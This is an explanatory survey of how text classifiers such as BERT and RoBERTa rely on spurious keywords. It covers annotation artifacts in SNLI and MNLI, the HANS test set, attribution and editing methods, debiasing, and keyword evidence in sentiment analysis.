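# Keyword reliance and spurious features in text classifiers

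## What it means for a classifier to rely on a word, and how to test it

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review. In natural language inference, the classifier takes two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) makes the second (the hypothesis) true, makes it false, or leaves the question open. These labels are called entailment, contradiction and neutral. For example, the premise "The square is completely empty" makes the hypothesis "Nobody is in the square" true, so the right label is entailment. But many classifiers learn the task from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,000 sentence pairs whose hypotheses crowdworkers wrote on request. In SNLI, the words "nobody is" occur only with the label contradiction, according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via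 LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025). For a classifier trained on this corpus, the word "nobody" is therefore evidence for contradiction, which is the wrong label here.

A classifier can therefore do well on SNLI either by comparing the two sentences or by reacting to words like "nobody", and we can't tell which from its accuracy alone. A classifier shows keyword reliance when its prediction depends mostly on one or a few words, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

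### The models in most of the experiments

Most experiments on keyword reliance used BERT, a language model from Google, or the closely related RoBERTa. Both read text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 tokens, so a rare word is split into several.

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) trains a model in two stages. The first, pretraining, used about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. The researchers picked 15% of the tokens at random, masked most of them, and trained the model to recover the originals from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one passage followed another. The second stage, fine-tuning, trains the model further on labelled examples of one task. It adds a single output layer that turns BERT's representation of the text into a probability for each label, and adjusts all the network's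 weights (110 million in the smaller version, which many of the experiments used). This takes an hour or less on one of Google's specialised chips. Task labels appear only in fine-tuning, so that is the stage at which a model can learn to associate "nobody" with the label "contradiction".

RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT. Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, trained it for longer and on 160 gigabytes of text, compared with BERT's 16, and dropped the training task that used consecutive passages. When the two models differ in how much they rely on a cue, the most likely reason is the difference in pretraining.

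These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and general-purpose language models can classify text from a written instruction without fine-tuning. But *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) still benchmarks the BERT family against prompted language models, and cites earlier comparisons that found it steadier and cheaper to run on tasks with fixed labels.

### Correlation, use and error

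Counting how often a word appears with each label in a dataset shows whether the word correlates with a label, but not whether a trained model uses the word. If the model does use it, whether that is a mistake depends on the task.

In MNLI, an inference dataset that covers several genres of text, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present as when it is absent (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026, *UNMASK*). This correlation alone doesn't show whether a BERT model trained on MNLI relies on "never". To test for reliance on such cues, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model propose surface patterns, kept ten with good statistical support, and checked whether editing each one out of example sentences shifted the prediction. Nine of the ten shifted BERT's predictions and six shifted RoBERTa's. The combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never"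 or "no" in the hypothesis had an odds ratio of 10 but shifted neither model's predictions, which shows that a model can leave a strong correlation in the data unused.

A classifier can mistakenly rely on a word that correlates with the label but doesn't affect it. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) gives the example "the pizza was amazing". If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews. But swapping "pizza" for "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while swapping "amazing" for "greasy" reverses it. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) describes a real classifier that gave positive weight to "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", but also to "animated" and "spielberg", which don't express sentiment.

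"Spielberg" is a spurious feature here, a property of the text that correlates with a label in the training data but does not determine the label in the task itself. A decision rule built on such a feature is a shortcut, which works on data like the training set and fails elsewhere. If the correlation comes from how the data was collected, the feature is an artifact. For example, crowdworkers tend to use "nobody" when they need to write a false sentence. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the problem as a correlation between feature and label that holds in the training data but would not hold in an ideal sample of the task.

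Not every word is as clearly spurious as "spielberg". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that are irrelevant to the label from features on which the label partly depends. "Not" is in the second group because removing it can reverse a sentence's meaning, so a classifier that ignored "not" would be worse than one that relied on it too much. Eisenstein concludes that nearly every word correlates with some label, and that we can tell which of these correlations are a threat only by using knowledge of the task.

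Ordinary test scores hide the harm from relying on a spurious word, because the test set usually comes from the same source as the training set. Researchers therefore also test on out-of-distribution data, which comes from another source or has different regularities. Alternatively, they divide the test set into groups by label and feature, such as negative reviews that mention Spielberg, and report the lowest accuracy in any group, called worst-group accuracy.

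### Counting words: the z-statistic

To check for a correlation, suppose a word occurs n times, and a share p̂ of those occurrences is in texts with a given label. Let p0 be the share to expect if the word had nothing to do with the label: 1/2 for two equally common labels, 1/3 for the three labels of SNLI. Then

z = (p̂ − p0) / sqrt(p0(1 − p0)/n)

The denominator is the standard error, the typical distance between p̂ and p0 that chance produces in n occurrences. If a word appears in 400 examples from a balanced two-label dataset and 60% of them are positive, the standard error is sqrt(0.25/400) = 0.025, and z = 0.10/0.025 = 4. If the word appears in only 25 examples with the same 60% rate, the standard error is 0.1 and z = 1, which is not unusual. Ranking by p̂ alone would give both cases the same rank.

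In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) used this statistic to search for words that carry information about the label in tasks where no single word should. They call such tasks competency problems. In a two-label task of this kind, a review containing "amazing" would be as likely to be negative as positive, because the label would depend on how the words combine. Researchers disagree about whether sentiment analysis should count as a competency problem, but the statistic is useful either way.

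Chance alone produces a z of 4 or more about once in 30,000 tests, so testing all 28,000 words in SNLI, as Gardner and colleagues did, could easily produce a false positive. They therefore raised the threshold to a z of about 5, which the word with a 60% share would need 625 occurrences to reach. A word's z also grows with n, so a high z is good evidence that a correlation exists but poor evidence that it is large. A word with a share of only 51% reaches z = 4 if it occurs 40,000 times, and in SNLI the two words with the highest z for the neutral label are "for" and "to".

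### Partial input

A partial-input test trains or tests a model on only part of the input to see how much of its accuracy that part explains. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the usual procedure, which is to cut every training and test example down to the chosen part, train a new model from scratch on the cut training examples, and score it on the cut test set. The paper's BERT classifier got 88.28% of SNLI right with both sentences and 70.10% with the hypothesis alone, where guessing would get about a third. Whether a hypothesis follows from a premise depends on both sentences, so many SNLI hypotheses must contain cues that predict their labels.

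High accuracy from the hypothesis alone is a finding about the dataset. A model trained with the premise as well may have learned to use it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took 300 SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise by hand so that the right label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI pairs labelled 76% to 90% of the rewritten pairs correctly for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. The model therefore mostly followed the premise, though the title slightly overstates the result.

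A low score from a model that sees only part of the input does not show that a dataset is free of spurious features. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that the two words together determined the label but neither helped alone. A model given only one of the sentences can only guess, while a model given both can label every pair correctly without understanding either sentence. Real data contain milder cases. When Feng and colleagues gave the hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise as well, its accuracy rose to 74.6%. Given only "camera" from the premise, the model correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because children near cameras in the training captions tend to be smiling.

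Another test leaves the trained model unchanged and cuts only the test input. Gardner and colleagues gave single words, with no other text, to a model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability on the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. This links the word counts to the model's behaviour, but Gardner and colleagues caution that a one-word input is very unnatural and that the model may treat the same word differently in a sentence.

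### Deleting and shuffling words

Deletion works on one text at a time. If f(x) is the probability the classifier gives a label for text x, the importance of token i is

a_i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Deleting a single word usually has little effect on a classifier. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found in *Double Trouble* that removing one token lowered the accuracy of BERT classifiers by 1 to 5 percentage points on three tasks, while removing about half the tokens lowered it by 16 to 26 points. However, a small drop does not prove that a word is unimportant. If a review contains both "amazing" and "masterpiece", a classifier can make the same prediction after either word is removed because it can still rely on the other.

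A large drop is also ambiguous. Text with missing words is unlike the training data, and neural networks tend to give lower probabilities on unfamiliar input, so the drop may reflect that unfamiliarity and not the loss of the word. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) raised this objection for language models, and the problem persists in newer ones. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024), an out-of-distribution detector often flagged texts with erased or masked words as unfamiliar to Gemma, a language model from Google. Pham and colleagues' numbers suggest that the problem is slight when one word is missing but serious when many are, as in input reduction, which keeps deleting words until hardly any remain.

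Replacing the word with a plausible one avoids leaving a gap, but the test fails when the replacement is the original word. Pham and colleagues give the example of a sentence about people preparing "hot air balloons", where BERT predicts "hot" for the gap before "air balloons" with a probability of 0.9997. The sentence and the prediction then stay the same, so "hot" gets an importance near zero regardless of how much the classifier relies on it.

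Shuffling a text keeps every word but destroys the order. BERT adds a position code to each token, so it has information about word order, and shuffling tests whether its accuracy depends on that information. If accuracy holds, the model did not need word order for those examples, though it may still have used twenty words rather than one. If accuracy falls, the model may still have been following a shortcut, because shortcuts can depend on order too. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted two invented tokens into texts and let the label depend only on which came first. BERT learned the rule almost perfectly, and shuffling these texts would ruin such a model's performance.

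### Counterfactual edits

A counterfactual edit changes one feature of a text, or its true label, and leaves the rest as it was. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, where the edit preserves the true label and the prediction should stay the same, from sensitivity tests, where the edit changes the true label and the prediction should change to match. Changing "pizza" to "movie" in Eisenstein's sentence is an invariance test, while Srikanth and Rudinger's rewritten premises are used for a sensitivity test.

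Replacing a word or number can expose a reliance that deleting it mostly misses. Some film reviews on the website IMDB include a rating such as "8/10" in the text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and took 100 test reviews that contained a rating. Deleting the rating changed the prediction for 9% of the reviews. Subtracting it from 10 changed 34%, and substituting a 1 in positive reviews and a 10 in negative ones changed 38%. After a deletion, the model could still use the rest of the review, but a false rating conflicted with the rest of the review, and in about a third of the reviews the model's prediction changed to match the rating.

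The method's weakness is that an edit seldom changes only one thing. Ravuru and Srivastava had one language model write the edits and another check that the correct label survived, and an audit found that it had survived in 94 of 100 accepted edits. Where several cues occurred in the same sentence, the edits removed them together, so the measured shift is an upper limit on the effect of any single cue. Null results are also hard to interpret. The same procedure tested 13 sentiment cues on BERT and confirmed none, which Ravuru and Srivastava expected because sentiment words are what the task measures. The result may instead come from how the edits were made. An edit that has to keep a review positive will often replace one positive word with another, so the prediction may change little even if the model depends heavily on positive words.

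### Attribution

Attribution gives each token a score for how much it contributed to a prediction. The deletion formula above is one way to compute these scores. Other methods use gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a token's numerical representation changes slightly. The scores are quick to produce and easy to display as highlights, but different methods can contradict each other about the same prediction. For one film review and one BERT model, Bastings and colleagues found that the word "eastwood" got the highest score in the sentence from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from a fourth. A developer could not use these conflicting scores to determine whether the classifier was reacting to actors' names.

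To find out which methods to trust, one study planted tokens that determined the label and confirmed that the model used them. Its accuracy on texts with the planted token was close to 100%, against 50% for a model trained without it. A faithful method should rank the planted token first. On short film reviews, ranking tokens by the size of the gradient did this 99% of the time for BERT. A common variant, which multiplies the gradient by the token's representation, did so 29% of the time for BERT but every time for an LSTM, an older type of network. A method that works on one model may therefore fail on another. Even a faithful method scores each token separately, so it cannot show that "not" mattered only because "amazing" came after it.

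## Natural language inference: words that give away the label

In natural language inference, no single word in the hypothesis can determine the label. "Nobody is in the square" is an entailment if the premise describes an empty square, a contradiction if it describes a crowded one, and neutral if it only mentions the weather. "Nobody" is therefore much harder to defend as evidence of contradiction than "amazing" is as evidence of a positive review, which makes inference the clearest case of a spurious keyword.

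### What the crowdworkers wrote

The cue comes from the way researchers collected SNLI. They showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked for three sentences: one that was definitely true given the caption, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give the example of a caption about a woman who sells bamboo sticks while talking to two men on a loading dock. The true sentence says that at least three people are on the dock, the possibly true one that the woman sells sticks to help provide for her family, and the false one that she is not taking money for any of the sticks. Crowdworkers can write such sentences quickly by making the caption vaguer, adding a purpose, or negating something.

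These recipes, repeated across half a million sentences, make some word pairs appear mostly with one label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* lists the word pairs most typical of each label in the SNLI training set. "Is sleeping" occurs 3,737 times and "a cat" 1,718 times, with 86% and 85% of those occurrences in contradictions. "A human" appears with the entailment label 93% of the time. All 587 occurrences of "tall human" are in neutral hypotheses, apparently because captions rarely mention height.

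Sleeping contradicts almost any activity in a photo, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that "cat" is common in contradictions because many of the photos show dogs. They also trace some of the habits to the instructions, which used a caption about two dogs running through a field as an example and gave "There are animals outdoors" as the true sentence. "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI. The sample neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses like this became typical of neutral hypotheses.

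Hypothesis length is also a cue. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

### Accuracy without the premise

To measure how well these cues together predict the label, Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats text as a collection of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, the figures were 53.9% and 35.4%.

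Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested an LSTM that saw only the hypothesis on ten inference datasets. It got 69.0% on SNLI and clearly beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six of the ten. The gain over the baseline was largest on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written specifically for the dataset. On three of the five datasets where people had only judged existing pairs, the model did no better than the baseline.

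Some of this accuracy comes from sources other than give-away words. In one automatically generated dataset, ungrammatical hypotheses tended to be false. In another, the model could correctly label "experts were sentient" as true and "the campaign was sentient" as false. Poliak and colleagues point out that this distinction reflects knowledge about the world, not an accident of data collection. Researchers therefore need to check the examples before attributing a high hypothesis-only score to artifacts.

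The SNLI result also holds for newer models. The 2025 study of word pairs trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact BERT-type model, and got 61.6% accuracy without the premise and 89.4% with it. It concludes that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably rests on spurious correlations. This conclusion is premature, because a model that sees both sentences may get the easy pairs right by comparing them. Srikanth and Rudinger tested RoBERTa with rewritten premises and found that it mostly did compare the sentences.

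Gururangan and colleagues tested how much models that read both sentences depend on the cues. They split each test set into easy pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and hard pairs, which it had mislabelled. The best of their three models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MNLI the scores were 87.6% and 64.1%. They took the gap as a sign that the models rely heavily on artifacts. But the gap probably overstates the reliance, because a contradiction with no negation in it may simply be harder to recognise, and 72.7% is still far above guessing.

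*Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) draws the opposite conclusion, that the pretrained models it tested do not exploit the artifacts, but its experiment may not show this. The experiment used models trained on complete MNLI pairs and removed the premise only at test time. BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, all pretrained models, fell to about 35%, the score for always giving the most common label, while one LSTM model kept 45%. A model that had never seen a missing premise might give every such pair the same label. It would then score about 35% however much it relied on "never" in ordinary pairs.

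### How biased writing produces an artifact

Gardner and colleagues worked out how an annotator's preferences affect the statistics of a dataset. In their model, a task has two equally common labels, 1 and 0, and a certain word carries no information about the label, so half of the examples containing it have each label. An annotator draws an example at random. If it has both the word and label 0, the annotator rejects it with probability r and draws again. Otherwise, the annotator keeps it.

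Let f be the share of examples that contain the word, and let A be the probability that the annotator ends up with an example that has the word and label 1. This can happen on the first draw, with probability f/2. It can also happen after a rejection, which has probability fr/2 and returns the annotator to the start:

A = f/2 + (fr/2)A, so A = f/(2 − fr)

The same reasoning for the word with label 0 gives

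B = (f/2)(1 − r) + (fr/2)B, so B = f(1 − r)/(2 − fr)

The share of the word's occurrences that have label 1 is then

p(y = 1 | word) = A/(A + B) = 1/(2 − r)

The share does not depend on how common the word is. With r = 0 it is 1/2, and with r = 1 the word occurs only with label 1. With r = 0.5 it is 1/1.5, or about 67%. For example, if 200 drafts contain the word, 100 with each label, the annotator rejects 50 of the unwanted ones, and 100 of the remaining 150 have label 1.

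SNLI has three labels. If annotators avoid a word equally with two of them, the third label's share becomes 1/(3 − 2r). The 86% for "is sleeping" corresponds to an r of about 0.92, and the 100% for "nobody is" to an r of 1.

Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because the expected share does not depend on the number of occurrences n. Only the random variation around it shrinks. The variance of a share p in n independent cases is p(1 − p)/n, which here gives

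variance = (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n)

(Gardner and colleagues mistakenly print this with the fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)² squared once more. At r = 0 their version gives 1/(16n), while the correct value is 1/(4n), which their z-test uses. Their argument still holds because both versions shrink as n grows.) With r = 0.5, the standard deviation is 4.7 percentage points for 100 occurrences and about 0.5 for 10,000, so the estimate from the larger dataset varies less around the wrong value of 67%.

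More data also makes weaker biases detectable. With r = 0.5, the expected z is √n/3, so the word passes the threshold of about 5 after 225 occurrences. With r = 0.1, the share is only 52.6%, and the word needs about 9,000 occurrences. Very common words such as "there", which has the highest z for entailment, can therefore stand out in SNLI. When Gardner and colleagues repeated the analysis on a random 24% of SNLI, far fewer words stood out.

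They suggest only that the outcome looks as if annotators drew and rejected examples in their heads, not that annotators really do so. The model helps explain which remedies can work. Hiring more annotators cancels out personal habits but not shared ones, and all the SNLI workers had the same guidelines and the same pool of photos, many of them of dogs. Deleting examples after collection can create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing every contradiction with the word "no" would leave "no" mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses.

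### Rewriting the premises

Editing works better, at least in theory. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong independence assumptions, edited examples are free of single-word artifacts if the edits change the label half of the time for each word. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* took a similar approach, starting with SNLI examples that contained the word pairs most specific to one label. It kept each hypothesis and had GPT-5 mini change the premise so that a different label became correct. For the hypothesis "The boys are outside", for example, the new premise puts the boys on a trampoline inside. The study kept only the edits that two language models both approved. In the resulting test set, "nobody is" appeared with the contradiction label exactly half of the time.

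The study scored consistency, the share of cases in which a model labels both the original pair and its edited version correctly. A hypothesis-only model must score zero because it gives the same answer to both. ELECTRA-Small trained on ordinary SNLI scored 63.5%, and further training on 14,631 originals and their edited versions raised this to 81.0%. Training on these pairs alone lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary pairs, freshly drawn for each pass through the data, kept accuracy at 88.4% with the same consistency. However, the same procedure produced the training and test edits, so some of the gain may come from the model adapting to the way GPT-5 mini changes captions.

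### Word overlap and HANS

A model can use the premise and still follow a shortcut. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed SNLI hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses. Workers often wrote a true sentence by leaving words out of the caption. A classifier could therefore learn to answer "entailment" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. Such a classifier wouldn't rely on any single keyword, but it would still decide by which words are present and ignore how they combine.

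*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) described three versions of this shortcut and counted the MNLI training pairs that support or contradict each one.

| Shortcut | Assumes that a premise entails | Example where it fails | Pairs for | Pairs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis built from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor → The doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
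| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | any complete phrase in its grammatical structure | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

Each row of the table includes the cases in the rows below it. A model may not learn much even from the 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis (such as "I don't care" paired with "I care"), and a model can handle those by learning one more keyword rule.

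To see whether models had adopted the shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They filled each template 1,000 times, for 30,000 pairs in all. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in any combination, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being implausible. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so answers of "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as non-entailment.

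"Right for the Wrong Reasons" (McCoy et al., 2019) tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI. All four had nearly perfect accuracy when the right answer was entailment, but mostly scored below 10% when it was not. Guessing would get 50%. BERT did somewhat better than the others on lexical overlap cases, where the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. It recognised 39% of the cases like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", which does not entail "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% of those where the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

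Scores this far below chance are much stronger evidence than a moderate drop on hard examples, because a model guessing at random would be wrong about half the time. McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the training data. Earlier work had found that the same BERT model can match verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects, so it had the information it needed to reject the swapped sentences. Adding HANS-like examples to the training set also made the failures less severe.

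### UNMASK: finding the cues automatically

McCoy and colleagues had to guess which shortcuts to test. UNMASK, a procedure that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, looks for shortcuts without starting from a list, and has been applied to MNLI.

1. GPT-4o read 5,000 training pairs in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed surface patterns that recurred in each batch. It wrote every pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any pair. One rule, for instance, is true if the hypothesis contains any of 21 negations. This step produced 625 rules.
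2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether the code matched the description and sent faulty rules back for rewriting. After the removal of broken and duplicate rules, 172 remained.
3. A statistical test on 70% of the pairs looked for rules associated with a label, with a correction for the large number of tests. Rules with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 had to pass again on the other 30%. Ravuru and Srivastava then kept the ten with the best average of odds ratio, coverage (how many of the label's examples the rule catches) and precision (how often the label is right when the rule is true).
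4. For each rule, they took the pairs where the rule was true but the correct label was a different one, and checked whether the classifier still leaned towards the associated label. All ten rules passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.
5. GPT-4o edited pairs so that the rule became false while the correct label stayed the same. The code itself confirmed that the pattern was gone. Qwen3-32B then labelled the edited pair without knowing the intended answer, and failed edits went back with feedback.
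6. A classifier counted as using the feature if the edits lowered its probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value under 0.01.

The ten rules match what researchers had found by hand. Three link versions of word overlap to entailment, six link negation and absolute words to contradiction, and one links long hypotheses to neutral. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Removing overlap shifted predictions the most, by 11 to 15 points, while removing negation from the hypothesis shifted them by about 8. Ravuru and Srivastava's introduction gives an odds ratio of 2.86 for "never", but their table of rules gives that figure for the whole list of 21 negations.

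The results are inconclusive for the one rule that neither model seemed to use, which pairs "always" or "every" with "never" or "no" and has an odds ratio of 10. Only 27 edited pairs were available, and the average shift on them was 7.4 points, nearly as large as for negation in general. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test this small had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so the models may well use the rule. The evidence that RoBERTa does not use three rules that BERT used also comes from small samples, of 47 to 78 pairs.

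The edits have their own weakness. They can leave negation in the hypothesis, as their published example shows. The original hypothesis says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. The edited one says that they "cannot" use it because the style is "unknown". The code counts the negation as removed because its list includes "can't" but not "cannot". A classifier that reacts to negation in general would still react to this sentence, so edits like this one make the measured reliance too small.

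### Product of experts

Once researchers know the cues, they can train a classifier to depend on them less. In product-of-experts training, a small "bias-only" model sees nothing but the cues, here a list of which UNMASK rules are true for the pair. During training, its probability for each label is multiplied by the main model's:

p(y) ∝ p_bias(y) × p_main(y)

The sign ∝ means the products are rescaled to add up to 1. Training adjusts the main model so this combined prediction fits the correct label. At test time, the main model makes predictions without the bias-only model.

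Suppose the hypothesis contains "never", and the bias-only model gives contradiction 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. If the main model has learned nothing yet and gives each label 1/3, the combined probabilities are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the correct label is contradiction, its probability is only 0.2 below 1, so the main model changes little and learns little about "never". If the correct label is neutral, its probability is 0.9 below 1, and the main model changes a lot. In ordinary training the gap would be 0.67 in both cases, so the method gives less weight to examples where the cue predicts the correct label and more to examples where it predicts the wrong one.

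Ravuru and Srivastava trained each model three times with and without this method. The table shows the models' average accuracy on HANS, in percent. The three middle columns cover only the pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Model and training | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 52.4 |
| BERT, product of experts | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 | 63.8 |
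| RoBERTa, ordinary | 80.5 | 30.2 | 40.7 | 74.5 |
| RoBERTa, product of experts | 88.4 | 36.4 | 52.0 | 78.0 |

BERT gained 11.4 points overall and lost about one point on MNLI. But its results varied widely between training runs, with scores of 37%, 51% and 75% on the lexical-overlap pairs. RoBERTa gained only 3.5 points, from a much higher start. Ordinary RoBERTa beat the specially trained BERT by more than 10 points, so better pretraining improved robustness more here than the correction did. Neither model came close to solving the subsequence cases.

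It is also unclear how much of BERT's gain depends on UNMASK's elaborate search. The same training brought BERT to 60.5% on HANS when the cues came from a simple count of label-specific words. Ravuru and Srivastava ran that comparison only once, and results vary so much between runs that the 3.3-point difference could be due to chance.

### Larger language models

Large models that label pairs from a written instruction do better on HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o was given no examples of the task and scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. The paper's BERT model, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 52% on HANS and answered "entailment" for 94.7% of the pairs. Part of the difference may be that GPT-4o was not fine-tuned on MNLI, which can teach a model the overlap shortcut. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and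 would probably score higher.

A larger model can still rely on a misleading cue after fine-tuning. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a different task in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 70 times as many weights as the smaller version of BERT, to choose among five diagnoses for a written medical case. Some of the training cases came with an early suggestion, which was right 70% of the time. The model then got 65.8% of the test cases right without a suggestion, but only 37.0% when the same clinical evidence came with a misleading one.

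A model can score higher on HANS without getting better at inference. When Min and colleagues added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's score rose from 82% to 87% on HANS but fell from 91% to 75% on MNLI. They found that the diagrams exaggerated small differences in wording, which made GPT-4o more likely to answer "non-entailment". This helps on HANS, where all the difficult pairs have that label, but hurts on ordinary pairs.

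*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested more recent models by deleting all the nouns from the input and measuring how much of each model's accuracy above chance remained. On MNLI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72% of it, GPT-4o 56%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 49% and Mistral Large 3 36%. A pair without nouns often contains too little information to determine the label, so RoBERTa's higher figure is consistent with greater use of the remaining cues, such as negation. But on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset, RoBERTa kept only 19% and GPT-4o 48%. RoBERTa's advantage on incomplete text therefore seems to depend on its training dataset, as one would expect if MNLI's artifacts caused it.

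## Sentiment analysis: when the keyword is real evidence

A single word in a review often comes close to settling the label, whereas no word in the hypothesis can do so in natural language inference. Someone who writes "superb" usually liked the film, so a classifier that relies on "superb" is using real evidence. It can still make mistakes by relying on the word in the wrong context, or by giving weight to other words that merely tend to appear near it.

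### Counting words in reviews

Classifiers based on individual words did well on reviews long before BERT. In 2002, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan's *Thumbs up?* trained three standard classifiers on 700 positive and 700 negative film reviews with the ratings removed. The features recorded which words and punctuation marks each review contained, with a tag on words that followed a negation. The best classifier, a support vector machine, labelled 82.9% of the reviews correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

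Another of the three, Naive Bayes, shows most plainly why this works. It treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and multiplies the pieces:

odds of positive = P(positive)/P(negative) × product over all words of P(word | positive)/P(word | negative)

Suppose "superb" is five times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and "boring" is five times as common in negative reviews. "Superb" multiplies the odds that a review is positive by 5 and "boring" multiplies them by 1/5, so the two cancel out. A neutral word like "script" then determines the prediction. If it is slightly more common in negative reviews, with a ratio of 0.7, the classifier predicts "negative". Most full-length reviews contain enough words with the same sentiment that "script" makes no difference.

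People are surprisingly poor at choosing words that indicate a review's sentiment. Two graduate students each listed words such as "dazzling" and "unwatchable", but counting those words gave accuracies of only 58% and 64%, partly because many reviews contained none of them. Pang et al. then used word frequencies, including those in the test data, to draw up a list of 14 items that reached 69%. It included "still", as in "Still, though, it was worth seeing", and the question mark, as in "What was the director thinking?"

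Adjectives alone did worse than expected. The support vector machine reached 75.1% accuracy using the 2,633 adjectives in the reviews, compared with 81.4% using the 2,633 most frequent words of any kind. Some of the extra accuracy must come from verbs like "love", but some may come from words that express no opinion.

In *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?*, Turney classified reviews without using any labelled examples. He scored each phrase by its association with the word "excellent" minus its association with "poor", then averaged the scores over the review. Accuracy varied with the subject, from 84% for car reviews to only 66% for film reviews. One likely reason is that film reviews also describe the plot, so a favourable review of a thriller may mention a terrible crime.

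### Negation, contrast and sarcasm

A word counter cannot handle "not superb" properly. The word "not" may lower the odds of a positive label a little, but "superb" still multiplies them by 5. To address this, Pang and his co-authors tagged every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that "good" after "not" became a different word from plain "good". The tags barely changed accuracy. Negated words are probably too small a part of a full-length review to change many results, so a high score on such reviews is weak evidence that a classifier handles negation.

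Contrast was a bigger problem, because many reviewers built up expectations and then overturned them. One wrote that a film "should be brilliant", praised the plot and the cast, and concluded that "it can't hold up". Another listed three things to hate about the Spice Girls, called the film awful, and then admitted to loving it. Nearly all the sentiment words in these reviews point to the wrong label, and the right one depends on a single clause. Pang and colleagues concluded that a classifier would need to identify which sentences give the reviewer's opinion of the film itself.

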